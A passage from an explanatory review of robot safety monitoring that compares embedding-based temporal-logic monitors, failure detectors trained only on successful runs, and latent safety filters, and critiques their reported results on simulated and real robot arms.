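| Stacking | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Sorting | 0.593 | 0.556 | 0.534 | 0.585 |
| MetaWorld | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

ETL's advantage is modest. With the F1-optimal threshold, it clearly beats the better competing detector on Stacking, beats it by only 0.008 on Sorting, and loses to logpZO on MetaWorld. With the conformal threshold, the only one with a guarantee, its average is nearly the same as logpZO's. All methods did poorly on Sorting. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that the changed test conditions there affect the embeddings in ambiguous ways.

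On MetaWorld, ETL correctly recognised the order of grasping and placing in all 24 test runs. But the conformal threshold again lowered recall, from 0.999 to 0.883 for grasping and from 1.000 to 0.916 for placing. Of the four predicates with reported recall in simulation, only "at goal A" had higher recall with the conformal threshold.

### Recordings of real robots

The last experiments used DROID, a large collection of recordings of real robot arms. Kapoor and colleagues divided five episodes into two to four phases each and compared ETL with Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model. The model had to judge from one frame and a description of the desired behaviour whether the robot had completed the phase.

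| Episode | Phases | ETL: F1 | ETL: order correct | Qwen2-VL-2B: F1 | Qwen2-VL-2B: order correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object to paper | 2 | 0.968 | yes | 0.493 | yes |
| Tap to spoon | 2 | 0.839 | no | 0.292 | yes |
| Chain of four steps | 4 | 0.531 | yes | 0.585 | no |
| White to blue cloth | 3 | 0.884 | yes | 0.335 | no |
| Bottles to stove | 3 | 0.844 | yes | 0.244 | no |
| Average or total | | 0.813 | 4 of 5 | 0.390 | 2 of 5 |

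ETL did much better on average, but this is weak evidence that embeddings are better than vision-language models in general. Qwen2-VL-2B is a 2024 model with only about 2 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. A single frame also lacks most of the information that distinguishes one phase from the next. In Agia and colleagues' test, GPT-4o raised far more false alarms when given one image instead of a video. With only five episodes, getting the order wrong in one changes the result by 20 percentage points.

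ETL also had an encoder suited to the data, taken from a video model trained on DROID itself. The encoder turned each frame into 3,840 numbers, and Kapoor and colleagues write that it separated the phases better than general-purpose encoders such as DINOv2. An engineer with a new robot may therefore not get the same results from an off-the-shelf encoder.

#### The gripper as ground truth

DROID has no labels for the phases of a task, so Kapoor and colleagues derived them from the gripper's sensor where possible and otherwise labelled the videos by hand. "Holding" means the gripper reading is above 0.5. "Released" means the reading is below 0.15 and the gripper was holding something earlier.

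The gripper reading is a state variable the robot already measures, so an STL monitor could evaluate "gripper − 0.5 ≥ 0" directly and would by construction agree perfectly with these labels. The experiment can show that an image encoder roughly reproduces a gripper sensor, but the encoder is unnecessary for these predicates. ETL would be more useful for concepts without a sensor, such as "the cup has spilled", for which people would have to provide the labels.

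A further test used wrist-camera images from 25 episodes in which the robot grasps and then releases an object, with 10 episodes for calibration and 15 for evaluation. "Holding" had a precision of 0.721 and a recall of 0.750. "Released" had a recall of 1.000 but a precision of only 0.162, and it agreed with the gripper sensor in 16.3% of frames, so the monitor must have reported "released" in almost every frame.

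Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless report that the monitor identified the order correctly in all 15 episodes. One would expect this result from a predicate that is nearly always true, because once the monitor has labelled any frame "holding", it will label a later frame "released". Every episode in the test contained a release, so a monitor that always output "yes" would also have scored 100%. A fair test would include episodes in which the robot never lets go.

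The "released" predicate failed because an open gripper approaching an object looks much like an open gripper moving away from one. No single image shows the difference, but the earlier frames do. An engineer could define a predicate for "open gripper" and let the formula supply the history:

F ( holding ∧ F open )

This formula requires the gripper to hold something at some point and to be open at some later point. The predicate then only has to recognise what a single image can show.

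### When different phases have similar embeddings

The wrong order in the "tap to spoon" episode had a related cause. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the episode's phases were poorly separated in the embedding space. Suppose the distances to a reference image range from 0.30 to 0.42 when the gripper is holding the cup, and from 0.38 to 0.60 when the cup is loose. A threshold of 0.42 detects every grasp but also counts some loose cups as held, while one just below 0.38 rejects every loose cup but misses some grasps. No threshold avoids both errors, and conformal calibration tends towards the higher threshold.

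Such an overlap is unavoidable when the images are identical, as with the hidden finger. But embeddings can overlap even when the images differ, because a distance adds up all the differences between two scenes, relevant or not. For example, an embedding might have 3,840 numbers, of which 20 depend on the grip. If losing the cup changes each of those 20 by 0.5, the embedding moves by √(20 × 0.25), or about 2.2. If dimmer light changes each of the other 3,820 by 0.1, the embedding moves by √(3,820 × 0.01), or about 6.2. The monitor would then measure a much bigger change from the dimmer light than from the lost cup.

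In Mootz and colleagues' simulated maze, how much safe and dangerous situations overlapped in an embedding space depended on what the encoder was trained to do. They measured overlap by dividing each space into cells. In the space of a world model trained without safety labels, almost every safe movement shared a cell with a dangerous one, and adding safety labels to the world model's training barely changed this. In the space of an encoder trained only on safety labels, fewer than half did.

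### Has the problem of definition gone away?

In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) argue that ETL "shifts the grounding problem rather than removing it". They prefer named predicates because an engineer can trace each verdict back to the facts that led to it. In their system, small classifiers read a cube's position from a world model's embedding, and a logic designed for legal rules determines what the robot may do. A simulated arm had to push the cube across a nine-cell grid without entering the centre.

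Their own results show that named predicates have drawbacks too. Over 400 runs, the robot kept the cube out of the centre 64.7% of the time, compared with 93% when the system received the true position. The cells were 13.3 centimetres wide, and the predicted position was wrong by 3.1 centimetres on average and by at least 19 centimetres in the worst 1% of cases. The system ordered the robot to move the cube out of the centre in 129 cases, and in 68 of them the cube wasn't there.

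However, when an error is measured in centimetres, an engineer knows what to do about it. When Waldner and colleagues widened the forbidden area by 4 centimetres on each side, compliance rose to 88.7%. An engineer can also tighten an ETL threshold, but nobody can say how many centimetres a change of 0.04 in embedding distance represents. The 2025 ETL paper suggests turning the embeddings of a violation back into images for people to inspect, which would show an engineer what the monitor responded to but not how to correct it.

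Waldner and colleagues also found that "in the centre cell" is ambiguous. The cube stayed out of the cell in 94.8% of runs when they scored by its centre, but in 65.5% when they scored the same runs by its whole footprint. An engineer who writes a predicate on position has to choose between these readings. If the predicate is instead defined by reference images of a cube in the cell, how a cube lying across the line is classified depends on how the encoder represents it and how people label such cases in the calibration frames.

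### Detecting failure without a rule

The two detectors that Kapoor and colleagues used for comparison need neither reference images nor a formula. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) developed logpZO for robots that learn from human demonstrations. These robots can fail in too many ways to list. Even on the simple task of putting a square on a peg, the same controller dropped the square early, dropped it late, placed it at various angles or never picked it up. Xu and colleagues therefore train the detector only on successful runs and treat unfamiliar situations as likely failures.

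PCA-kmeans compresses the embeddings from training, groups them around 64 centres and measures the distance from a new embedding to the nearest centre. This has the same form as an ETL predicate with 64 reference points. logpZO trains a network that transforms familiar observations into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The score is a transformed observation's squared distance from the centre of that distribution, which is usually large for unfamiliar observations.

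Conformal prediction on successful runs then gives a threshold that changes over the course of the task. In a new successful run, the score stays below the threshold throughout with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee limits false alarms but not the number of failures the detector misses. ETL's guarantee instead limits overlooked occurrences of a concept.

Xu and colleagues used 2,000 runs for each simulated task and 50 for each task on a real two-armed robot that folded towels or wiped up spills. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. The best method in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they rely on choosing the best method after seeing the results. logpZO took at most 0.04 seconds per step. The consistency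 check from Agia and colleagues' Sentinel took 1.45 seconds and usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have finished.

An unfamiliar scene doesn't always mean the robot has failed. When the real robot was given a crumpled towel next to a spatula, or a green towel instead of a white or grey one, detectors calibrated under the original conditions flagged most runs, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of the successful runs were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Recalibrating with successful runs from the new setting helped, but the engineer has to collect such runs for every new setting.

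These detectors can check only one requirement, that a run should look like the successful ones. They can't identify which rule the robot broke or enforce a rule that wasn't followed in the demonstrations. If the people who trained the robot often carried the cup over a laptop, the detector would treat that as normal. An ETL monitor with a reference image of a cup above a laptop could raise an alarm, but only if someone had thought of the danger beforehand.

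### Latent safety filters

A monitor based on resemblance reports a problem once the current image looks wrong. A *latent safety filter* tries to prevent the problem by predicting how the embedding will change. It uses a world model f, which computes the next embedding from the current embedding z and an action a. A function ℓ is negative when an embedding represents a failure. The filter learns a value V that approximately satisfies

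V(z) = min ( ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) )

V is the lowest safety margin that the robot will reach if it always takes the safest available action. If V is negative, the robot can no longer avoid the failure, like the car that is too close to brake in time. Before each action, the filter computes V for the predicted next embedding. If V is too low, the filter replaces the action with a safer one.

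*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced this design, using a classifier for one fixed type of failure as ℓ. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses a similar learned value to correct actions smoothly instead of switching abruptly to the safer action. Both methods depend on the embedding containing the features the safety rule is about, which Kim and colleagues call a central assumption of the approach.

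*AnySafe* replaces the classifier with resemblance to an image the user supplies during operation. In one demonstration, a person steered a robot arm to sweep chocolates across a table. The user showed the system a picture of chocolates in a forbidden area, and the filter intervened when the real chocolates approached that area. With a different picture, the same filter protected a different area without retraining.

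In a test with the simulated car, a filter that used distances between the world model's original embeddings classified 48% of unsafe states as safe. *AnySafe* adds a small network, a *projector*, trained to give two embeddings a high similarity only when the car is in nearly the same place. This reduced the share to 8.2%. When the filter took control from a safe starting position, it kept the car safe in 92.4% of cases, compared with 83.6% without the projector. Kapoor and colleagues' thresholds can't correct the original distances, because a threshold changes how close two embeddings must be but not which differences affect the distance.

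*AnySafe* sets its threshold with conformal prediction, using pairs of images labelled as similar. The guarantee covers recognizing a forbidden situation in the current embedding. However, the filter applies the same threshold to the predicted value V, and the guarantee doesn't cover the additional errors in V. The system also can't be expected to handle an image unlike those in the world model's training data.

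A latent safety filter can act before a violation, but it can express only "never reach a situation like this". It cannot express a sequence such as ETL's "first A, then B", or require that the robot ever complete its task.

The projector also limits what a user can specify with an image. In the sweeping task, it learned similarity from the positions of the objects in the camera image. Suppose a user shows the robot a picture of chocolates on a red napkin because the napkin must stay clean. If someone then moves the napkin, the filter will keep protecting its old location.
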